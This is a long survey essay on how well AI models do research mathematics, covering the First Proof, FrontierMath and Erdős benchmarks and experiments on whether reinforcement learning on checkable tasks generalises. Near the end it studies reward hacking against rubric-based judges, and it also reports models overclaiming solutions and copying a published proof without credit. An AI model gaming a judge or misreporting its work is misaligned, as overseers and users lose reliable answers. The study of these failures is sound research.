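An expert who reads a proof closely can notice things that no benchmark measures, such as which idea came from an obscure paper or where an author invented a term to avoid confusion. Litt's comparison of human and AI solutions is valuable for this reason. But experts can describe only the models they have used. Gowers typically gets OpenAI's new models just a few days before release, and AI companies keep their strongest systems in-house for longer. Experts' assessments also become outdated quickly. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt bet in 2025 that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and he conceded the bet in 2026.

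Almost everyone cited here has something to gain or lose. Barak and Nguyen have worked for companies that sell AI models, Litt gave his August talk at OpenAI's invitation, and Bessis has founded a machine-learning company. On the other hand, mathematicians have careers to protect. In October, András Juhász, an Oxford professor who says he too fears for his job, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that many recent statements confuse such worries with the question of what mathematical research is for.

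Testimony is more persuasive when it goes against the witness's interest or earlier position, as Gowers's concession about his own research group does. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI before he signed the declaration in September. His change of mind, however, was mostly about the companies' aims, and he did not come to think less of the models. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose response appears in the same collection as Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding. But he asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proofs and stop there, a question the declaration does not answer.

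Expert testimony about taste has a further weakness, because the standard for taste is the experts' own judgment. When AI contradicted most experts on the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, a proof or a short calculation settled the matter. If a model recommended a definition that experts thought pointless, they would have no comparable way to find out who was right.

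## Tests on unpublished and unsolved problems

A model's taste is hard to measure, but mathematicians can measure how often it proves the statements it is given. This requires fixing a list of problems in advance and reporting every result, including failures. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao reduces most claims about AI in mathematics to a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some research-level tasks in some fields with some success rate. Company announcements usually omit several of these details. A test provides them, but only for one set of problems and the models available at the time.

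### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten questions from their own unpublished research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. The mathematicians already had a proof of at most five pages for each question. They kept the proofs encrypted for a week while anyone could try the problems, then released them on 13 February.

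The organisers of the February round did not grade the solutions, which mathematicians discussed informally online, and could not verify how much people had helped the models. Several entries seemed to come from week-long conversations between mathematicians and a chatbot. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could separate the human contribution from the machine's in such cases. OpenAI used an internal model, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), so outsiders could not repeat its attempt.

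*First Proof Second Batch* describes the June round, which the organisers ran entirely themselves. They gave four systems the same ten problems and 24 hours, with no human input, and allowed only publicly available models. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, split a problem into steps and check the work. Thirty referees marked the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one.

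The organisers chose problems that each needed an unusual idea and had a proof of no more than eight pages. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies during the test. The organisers also tried the candidate problems on several models for up to 30 minutes each, and dropped two whose answers were close to published results. This screening made the test harder than a random sample of lemmas, but the page limit made it much easier than most research. The models were working on questions that somebody had already solved, whereas a mathematician facing an open question does not know whether it has an eight-page answer, or any answer.

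Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems, counting solutions that needed at most minor revisions. The best was ProofCouncil, a harness that a team from Zurich and Aarhus built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. It solved six problems and couldn't answer another because of a technical fault. GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four of the nine problems that ProofCouncil attempted, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). The harness cost about $350 a problem and the model alone about $12. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* judged the models useful but deeply flawed.

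A proof with bad citations could still count as a solution in First Proof, because the organisers told referees never to rank a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions". Richard Schwartz, a geometer at Brown University, had recently proved that you can make a Möbius band (a strip with a half twist and its ends joined) out of paper only if the strip is more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he changed the question so that his theorem did not directly apply, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof to the new setting. None gave him proper credit, and some even copied his labels. The organisers wrote that they would have called this plagiarism in a human's paper. Seeing that an old proof can be adapted is a mathematical skill, but it is different from finding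 the original idea.

Other solutions had more new content. One system proved a result about random processes that had taken the three contributors four to five weeks, and its proof impressed the referees by taking a different route from theirs. But no system made real progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks at a third of his working time. Broad knowledge should have helped with a problem about weighted coin tosses, but ProofCouncil didn't recognize that its main tool amounted to a well-known conjecture about sums of numbers. It therefore missed a published theorem that would have extended its answer. The contributors' main idea was to make that connection.

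First Proof (2026) released the results of a third round on 14 October, with ten new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately instead of giving a single grade, so a correct solution with bad citations could be recognised as such. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which tries another system on the same problems, gives the organisers' totals for correctness.

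| System | Main model underneath | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege (from Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Astra's attempt at all ten cost $36, less than a third of what GPT-5.5 Pro had cost in June. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $1,888.

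Ten problems is a small sample. A system that solves 40% of such problems on average would still get seven or more right about one time in twenty, and a system that solves 90% would get seven or fewer about as often. Astra's true rate could therefore be almost anywhere between 40% and 90%. For the same reason, MerLean's score does not prove that its harness made Astra worse, though it does suggest that adding steps and checks to a good model does not always improve it.

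Kimi K3's zero is harder to attribute to luck. Every submission from this open-weight model, which anyone can download, contained major errors. In May, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed models on general benchmarks. First Proof's reviewers placed K3 behind a closed model from the previous December. If general benchmarks were a good guide to research mathematics, the gap should have been much smaller, though a better harness might have closed some of it.

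### FrontierMath

Epoch runs its own tests, called FrontierMath. The main collection has 338 problems that mathematicians wrote for it and whose answers they know. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run code while it works, then submits an answer, often a whole number, which a program checks. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Tier 4 is a set of 43 especially hard problems, some of which take days.

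Scores on Tier 4 have risen so far that the test can now hardly separate the leading models. In January GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% for the new model, which leaves about one problem unsolved.

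OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which makes people suspicious of its scores. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back. This is somewhat reassuring, since we would expect the opposite if OpenAI had trained the model on the answers. In June, Epoch dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. A model that answered a faulty problem correctly could have been marked wrong, so scores from before June may be too low, which affects comparisons over time.

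The problems are a limited guide to research ability because a model could give the correct number without being able to prove it is correct, and because somebody already knew the answer to every question. Epoch has built two further tests of problems with no known answers.

### Epoch's open problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also includes a list of open problems, which had grown to 50 by the end of July. Epoch accepts a problem only if a program can recognise a solution. For example, a Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Finding one was an open problem, but a program can check a candidate by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. Mathematicians also sort the problems into categories by how much a solution would matter.

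The first problem AI solved was a minor one. Will Brian, who had posed it with Paul Larson in 2019 and failed several times to solve it, had put it in the "Moderately Interesting" category (Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*). Brian planned to write up the solution for publication, but in July Epoch dropped the problem from the list because it considered it not notable enough. Epoch had already dropped another problem that AI had solved, because it judged that no solution to that problem would be publishable by itself.

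The less interesting problems were solved first, but more important ones followed within a few months. In late July, a proof that came mainly from GPT-5.6 Pro settled a problem in the "Solid Result" category. In August, a researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and Claude. The same month, Huang and colleagues solved a long-standing problem about M23, a group of symmetries, with help from AI.

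The number of problems AI has solved depends on how credit is assigned. Epoch at first credited the M23 solution to people, because one of its authors had said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and reclassified several problems under it.

Epoch's decisions also make the list less useful as a record of success rates. A problem often looks less interesting once someone has solved it, and if Epoch removes such problems, the remaining list understates what AI can do. Since June, Epoch's website has not displayed failed AI attempts, although Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says the list is meant to provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's successes. Epoch also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems ask for an object that doesn't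 exist, so no model could solve them.

### Erdős problems

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoid this last difficulty by requiring a model to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so a false conjecture is as fair a task as a true one. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website, picking ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures (3%), and the other four models resolved none.

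Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on Bloom's problems in the same month. The difference shows how much a score depends on who chose the problems and why. Tier 4 has problems that a specialist could solve in days, while Bloom looked for ones that had remained unsolved for decades despite attention.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of 6 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. The 17 are not directly comparable with Astra's two, because they include solutions by any solver, with any budget and any number of attempts. The benchmark also requires a complete Lean proof within the budget. If a proof relies on a standard theorem missing from Mathlib, the model has to formalise that theorem too, which may use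 more of the budget than the new argument. A model could therefore find a correct proof and still score nothing, so 3% is better read as a minimum.

Bloom says the choice of conjectures was personal. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different. He says a single insight might settle all seven, so the list amounts to fewer than 68 independent trials.

OpenAI's October release is the largest test for which the number of problems attempted is known, although the company was testing its own model. Its 9% success rate includes partial results. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions by OpenAI's account, and that another 27% settled special cases. That is roughly 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Within four days OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues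 consider normal for new mathematics.

### A random sample of conjectures

Bloom's list and OpenAI's both favour important problems, but most research questions are more ordinary. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) sampled research questions at random, drawing one conjecture from each of 200 recent mathematics preprints. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those that remained, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those left after that. Each model saw the previous attempts. The median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71.

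The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, covering about 60% of the conjectures. A fresh copy of the same model then accepted 84% of these, or about 105. No expert checked them, and two copies of one model may make the same mistake, so fewer than 105 are probably correct.

Many of the accepted solutions were also less significant than they seemed. About 60% of the counterexamples from the first two models were "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another answer was a graph with one vertex. Jenne and colleagues had told the models to read each conjecture as its authors intended, and in cases like these whoever posed the conjecture had probably just forgotten to write "non-trivial". Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures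 that a later preprint had already settled, though three of the nine contained an argument of their own.

Even with generous discounts, models resolve a far higher share of ordinary conjectures than of Bloom's. Jenne and colleagues suggest this is partly because many published conjectures are not problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Their authors had never seriously attempted some of them, and expected quick progress on others. These questions lacked an expert's attention, and a model can supply something like it for a dollar.

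The models rarely invented new concepts. Of 410 responses, successful or not, 340 contained no new definitions. This is only a rough measure of originality, since a short counterexample doesn't require a new definition, but it is consistent with Litt's remark in February that models tend to plough ahead.

### Tests of research judgement

Apart from studies such as Gangloff's, few tests measure whether a model has good judgement about research, and most of the evidence is a by-product of tests of proving. Those tests can leave out the most original work, as happened with one of First Proof's June problems, submitted by Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA. The question was whether a certain shape, built from crossing curves, can always shrink to a point. Sarkar wrote that the novelty lay in the definition of the shape, and that its properties were fairly easy to deduce once you understood it. He and his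 colleagues spent two or three hours trying to prove part of the claim before they looked for a counterexample and found one at once. ProofCouncil answered the question correctly, but the contributors had already written the definition.

Jenne and colleagues came closest to measuring nose in Gowers's sense. When their models failed, the typical report still contained five to eight smaller results with proofs and gave the impression that a solution was near. Neither the length of a report nor the number of results in it predicted whether the next model would succeed. Gowers had noticed much the same in answers from ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. But the partial work was sometimes useful. Of the 11 proofs Astra Pro found, seven built on the earlier attempts and four took a different approach. In some cases the later model's output also labelled a claim in an earlier attempt as false.

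Predicting which conjectures can be solved is a related skill. Before the test, a language model rated how likely each conjecture was to be solved soon. The average rating was 0.34 for conjectures the solvers later proved and 0.26 for those they left unresolved. The difference is statistically significant, but the two groups' ratings overlap so much that a researcher could not reliably use them to choose a problem.

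Whether models admit failure is easier to test. Jenne and colleagues told the models that a false claim was much worse than an honest "unresolved", and GPT-5.6 Sol answered "unresolved" for 118 of the 200 conjectures on its first attempt. Even so, between 15% and 20% of the solutions that the first two models claimed failed the review. In First Proof's June round, OpenAI supplied instructions for its model not to return until it had a complete proof, which left the model little room to admit failure.

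First Proof changed the incentive in October by scoring each solution from −1 to 1 and giving 0 for no answer. Simplifying a little, suppose a model has a probability p of being right, and a wrong answer scores −1. Its expected score if it answers is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which is above zero only when p is more than one half. A model that knows its own limits should therefore submit only the solutions it thinks are more likely right than wrong. Anthropic's Siege declined five problems and got three of its other five right. That is just above the break-even point, but five answers are too few to show that it chose well, and other systems solved all the problems it declined. Humanize would have done better to submit nothing.

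Refereeing is a fourth kind of judgement. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) compares the marks people gave submitted proofs with those given by three smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. This comparison shows whether a model can find the mistakes that people find. A journal referee also has to decide whether a correct result deserves publication, and the only standard for that decision is what other referees think.

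### Uneven ability

Models that can do hard mathematics are less consistent than people at the easier parts of a mathematician's job. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten research problems, but reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. A graduate student who could prove these results would have little trouble listing the papers behind them. Writing was also a weakness, and a third of the answers from ProofCouncil, the best system, got a negative average score for exposition.

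Wei's law offers an explanation, since a program can check a proof much more easily than it can check whether the proof gives fair credit. But some of the weakness may come from how people use the models. ProofCouncil used the same model, Astra, and raised the number of solutions with adequate citations to seven, so Astra evidently can find more of the right papers when a harness makes it search for them. However, when Jenne and colleagues asked for precise citations and allowed web searches, GPT-5.6 Sol typically ran about 40 searches per conjecture and seemed to concentrate on the literature and give less attention to the problem.

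The trivial counterexamples are another case of a strong model failing at something easy, here guessing what an author meant. It is less clear whether Astra has this weakness. Five of Astra Pro's six counterexamples were non-trivial, but it was tested only on the conjectures that earlier models had left unresolved, which had no easy counterexamples left to find.

Models' abilities also vary between fields. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall index and separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. In September, according to its *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with a record 170 but scored 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software, although its overall score of 164 was two points below Astra's. Most generations of Claude have also been relatively stronger in software. These gaps are small, and both models are strong in both fields. But software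 engineering is one of the fields most like mathematics, so if the best model at mathematics is not the best at software, a lead in mathematics is an even less certain guide to performance in history or strategy.

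## Whether training on checkable problems improves other work

When a model such as GPT-6 Astra does well at both mathematics and software, outsiders can't tell whether one skill led to the other, because AI companies publish little about how they train their models. Training experiments can test whether one skill leads to the other, and the results researchers should expect depend on what checking answers contributes to training.

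### Why a reliable check helps twice

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, gives two reasons why automatic checks are so useful to developers. First, if people have to mark every attempt during training, the developer's budget limits the number of attempts, and difficult tasks need expensive experts. With an automatic check, the main limit is computing power. Second, after training, the model can attempt the same problem many times and the check can pick out an attempt that worked. OpenAI's o3 made 1,024 attempts at each problem when it scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, but OpenAI did not disclose how it chose among them.

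Both uses depend on how often the judge accepts bad work. The judge may be a program, a person or another model. Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts are good, and that the judge accepts a good attempt with probability t and a bad one with probability f. Of all the attempts, a share pt are good and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are bad and accepted. The share of accepted attempts that are good is therefore

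pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a careful judge accepts 95% of good attempts (t = 0.95) and 5% of bad ones (f = 0.05). If half the attempts are good, 95% of the accepted ones are good. That share falls to 16% if 1 attempt in 100 is good, and to 0.2% if 1 in 10,000 is good. With a proof assistant, f is close to 0, so the share stays near 100% however rare good attempts are. A model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts is therefore useful, but a model that writes a brilliant policy paper at the same rate isn't, because this judge would accept about 500 bad papers along with it.

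An acceptance by this judge multiplies the odds that an attempt is good by t/f, which is 19. A second, equally accurate judge whose mistakes are unrelated multiplies the odds by 19 again, raising the probability from 16% to 78%. If the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, its approval adds nothing.

Mistakes affect training differently. If they are random, the average reward is f + (t − f)p, which still rises with p, the share of good attempts, so training still pushes the model towards good work, only a little more slowly. But if the judge reliably accepts some particular kind of bad work, such as confident essays with invented references, the model can get more reward by producing more of it, and f goes up as training continues.

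### Work that nobody can test

Toner wrote in 2025 that progress over the next couple of years would depend largely on where else, beyond mathematics and code, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how far gains in those areas spill over into other tasks. The first is about whether the training method carries over, and the second is about whether the ability does.

She warns against confusing work that is easy to check with work that has a definite answer. A laboratory prediction has a definite answer but is slow to test. A poem that must obey a set of rules has no single right answer, but a program can easily check whether it obeys them. Developers could use that check to train a model to follow the rules, but it would not measure the poem's quality.

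Even a very encouraging answer on grading would leave out work that nobody can test. Developers can have a language model grade that work, but Toner notes that nothing guarantees the grade will reflect what people care about. To measure spillover to such work, researchers have to judge it without a reliable test. Toner guessed that developers would find automatic checks for a small share of what people want from AI, and that the skills learnt there would carry over well enough for developers to train the rest on small, hand-made sets of hundreds or thousands of examples in each area.

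Yudkowsky claims that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything people can definitely test. In the comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that may go further. He counts building AI as testable work, so the methods might also improve work without a test indirectly, if AI that is better at building AI builds models with better judgement. But developers can definitely test a new model only on tasks that have tests, so this also depends on how far ability carries over from those tasks to the rest.

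### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 published models that did well at mathematics and found that most had not improved much at other things. To find out why, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had learnt to predict text but had no later training. One copy learnt mathematics by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. Another copy imitated a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on four tests of each kind.

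| Kind of test | Original | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Little reasoning (conversation, following instructions, avoiding false statements) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the model on other tasks, while imitation damaged skills it already had. A possible reason, according to Huan and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning mainly changed how often the model used logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation changed its use of many words unrelated to the task.

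Much of the gain in other reasoning came from one test of planning problems, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4. The copy trained by imitation scored even higher, at 68.6, so the original model may have been failing for a simple reason, such as the form of its answers, that almost any training would have fixed. On the other three reasoning tests, reinforcement learning added about 9.5 points on average. A program or a simple comparison can mark the answers to every test in the study, so the results measure carry-over only from one kind of checkable work to another.

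The effect also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues had used. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The Gemma model had already been trained as an assistant, so it may have had less to gain from the extra training and more to lose.

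Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by supposing that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics makes the strategies that work there more likely and the others less likely. In the extreme case, only the favoured strategies survive, in the same proportions as before, and the chance that the model picks a suitable one for a new task becomes

(earlier chance of a strategy both favoured and suitable) / (earlier chance of a favoured strategy)

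For example, suppose the model picked strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training eliminates C while keeping A and B in the same proportion. The chance of picking the right strategy rises from 50% to 62.5% on a new task that needs A, but falls from 20% to zero on one that needs C. Training on mathematics might therefore make a model worse at open-ended work that needs strategies this training never rewards, such as considering two explanations of an event at once. Cheng and colleagues did not test work of that kind.

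They did find signs of narrowing in the Qwen model. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after, and had a language model identify the strategy behind each answer. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question had used.

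Narrowing can reduce the benefit of making many attempts. The trained models often solved more mathematics problems on the first try than the originals did, but fewer within 1,024 tries. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, training raised the first-try success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of puzzles solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

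Carry-over can even fail between problems of the same type. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to find the inputs that produce a given output when a simple function is applied to a string of digits. For example, replacing each digit with its remainder after division by 5 turns both 38 and 83 into 33, so a model given 33 should be able to name both. An efficient solver works backwards from the output, noting that each 3 must come from a 3 or an 8. An inefficient one guesses whole strings and tests them, which is impractical for long strings because there are ten billion strings of ten digits.

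After training on 18 functions, the model was about 90% accurate on six functions it had never seen, and it usually worked backwards. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder by asking for more solutions, using longer strings or choosing functions that change a string's length. The share of answers in which the model worked backwards fell from 85% to below half on three of the four harder sets, and accuracy fell to 6% on the functions that change length. In most of the failures, the model listed possible digits until it ran out of space.

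Adding a second kind of training problem, each with only one solution, nearly doubled the use of backward reasoning on the harder problems and greatly improved accuracy. This is surprising because the added problems resembled the harder ones less than the original training problems did. Pang and Wang think the added problems helped because having only one solution made working backwards more certain. They kept the reward the same, whereas Gowers proposed changing it to penalise dead ends.

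Skills do carry over from one checkable field to another when the training problems are suitable. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes another 7-billion-parameter model, trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, with no mathematics in either stage. The share of very hard mathematics problems it could solve within 32 tries rose from 16% to 36%. Reinforcement learning had also made the model less likely to propose hypotheses and to backtrack from a failed line of thought. A bonus for these steps added a further 7 percentage points compared with a matched run without it.

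### Does practice at mathematics make a better chatbot?

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training carries over to open-ended requests of the sort people send to a chatbot. They varied the problems a model practises on separately from the source of its reward, though developers usually change the two together. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, and trained each copy on 5,000 prompts. Some copies got a reward when a program matched their final answer to the answer key. Others got a score, given without an answer key, from a preference model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would like better.

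| Practised on | Source of reward | Mathematics | Code | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Preference model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

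The chat scores are the percentage of comparisons in which a language model judge prefers the copy's answer to a reference answer. Training on mathematics with an answer key produced nearly half as much improvement on AlpacaEval as training on chat did, and about 70% as much on Arena-Hard. This carry-over is substantial, but the original model had never been trained to answer requests, so some of the gain may just come from learning to give a proper answer.

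Training on more checkable problems did not close the rest of the gap. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner-4B, a model that other researchers had trained on 230,000 questions with known answers from many fields. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Training on more chat requests kept raising the score, from 34.8 after about 1,000 requests to 46.4 after 3,000 and 61.2 after 5,000. These results are consistent with Toner's guess that a few thousand examples can train a model for an area without checkable answers. But much of the human effort had gone into the preference model, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of people's choices.

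The carry-over in the opposite direction was stronger. Training on chat with a preference model raised mathematics and code scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. This makes it unlikely that the model learned much new mathematics from the answer key. More likely, a short run of almost any sensible training brings out reasoning the model had already picked up from text. Each run took about three hours on one machine with eight processors, so the experiment can't show what happens when a company trains a far larger model on difficult mathematics for months. A model with 8 billion parameters did show much the same pattern, with AlpacaEval scores of 35.6 after mathematics training and 63.6 after chat training.

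The size of the gap also depends on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced the original judge with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained copy's lead over the mathematics-trained one on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13. No people judged the answers, and the preference model and both judges may favour the same kinds of answer. In that case, some of the remaining lead would come from the copy having learnt to produce those kinds of answer. They may favour longer answers, for example, since training with the preference model made answers longer. But the gap on Arena-Hard persisted when Yin and colleagues used a scoring method that discounts length and formatting.

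The practical conclusion for developers is to train on both kinds of task. A copy trained on mathematics with an answer key and then on chat with a preference model scored 83.2 in mathematics, the best of the small copies, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, slightly above a copy trained only on chat. It scored only 48.8 on AlpacaEval.

### Training on stories

A chat request usually has a fairly short answer. Fiction is a harder test, because people disagree about what makes a story good and a chapter takes a long time to read. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, found a way to train a model on fiction without a judge. They collected 30 books published in or after 2024 and gave the model a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next. The model had to write a detailed plan for the next chapter.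 A second copy of the model, which received no training, then measured how much the plan helped it to predict the chapter that the author had really written. The improvement was

100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between at each point. A plan that reduced it by 2%, from 20 to 19.6, earned the full reward. Plans that helped less earned part of the reward or nothing.

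People whose jobs involved creative writing then compared chapters written from different plans. Gurung and Lapata fitted a statistical model to their choices and estimated that readers would prefer the trained model's chapters to those the same model wrote before training 64.7% of the time, and to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time. Each estimate rests on only 20 comparisons. If readers had no preference, the trained model would still win 13 or more of 20 comparisons about one time in eight, so the 64.7% figure could easily be luck. The 76.5% figure is less likely to be luck, but part of that advantage comes from planning at all, which the model could also do before training. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the real author's chapter to any of the models' chapters.

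This result is evidence that the method can carry over beyond mathematics, since Gurung and Lapata took a technique developed for mathematics and code and built a new reward for it. They did not test whether skill at mathematics helps with fiction, or the reverse, although the result is sometimes cited as evidence that AI's progress generalises beyond mathematics. The new reward is also biased, because it measures how well a plan anticipates one author's choices, so an excellent plan for a different chapter receives no reward. In 60 comparisons, the reward's correlation with readers' preferences was 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

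A newer system uses language models as judges instead. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to write one chapter at a time while keeping a record of the story's facts. The model gets no reward unless it finishes the chapter and updates the record. Language models then score the result and look for contradictions. Their instructions label the story "untrusted story data" to keep them from following any commands written in it. The final evaluation also uses a language model as judge, which makes it practical to evaluate every chapter but can't show whether a human reader would enjoy the book.

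### Written marking criteria

To make a model's judgements more reliable, developers can give it a list of criteria. For a medical question, the list might include naming the likely cause, mentioning a dangerous side effect and advising the patient when to see a doctor. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer satisfies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, reports an experiment in which using answer keys for closed problems and criteria for open-ended ones did better than using either alone. But when Yin and colleagues used answer keys for mathematics and a preference model for chat, mathematics scores were slightly higher and the AlpacaEval score was lower than with the preference model for both.

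Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), at the data company Scale AI, studied how such rewards go wrong in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own criteria. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models, which took no part in the training, marked the same answers against the same criteria. Whenever the judge newly credited an answer with meeting a criterion, they recorded whether the whole panel disagreed.

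With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% during scientific training. Systematic mistakes by the judge should produce this rise in f. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine, so it wasn't just a weakness of the smallest model. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

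The judges' mistakes followed regular patterns. They often accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or credited a point that the answer had only implied. In other cases they accepted an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other, but in almost the same proportions. That weakens the case for adding a second model as a judge, since similar models are likely to make similar mistakes.

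Even a judge that applied the criteria well did not guarantee better answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training had made the answers 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise, 1.10 points less relevant and 0.85 points less accurate.

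The likely cause is that about 90% of the weight in the criteria was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% was for avoiding faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. A long answer crammed with facts satisfies a list of what to include, even if some of the facts are wrong. Criteria for a history essay would have the same problem, since they could require the main causes of a war but could hardly anticipate every bad argument about them.

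The panel's preferences are an imperfect measure of which answers were better. On medical and scientific questions, it agreed with human experts about as often as experts agree with one another, but Mahmoud and colleagues concede that the panel's members might share flaws with the judges used in training. They also ran each training set-up only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

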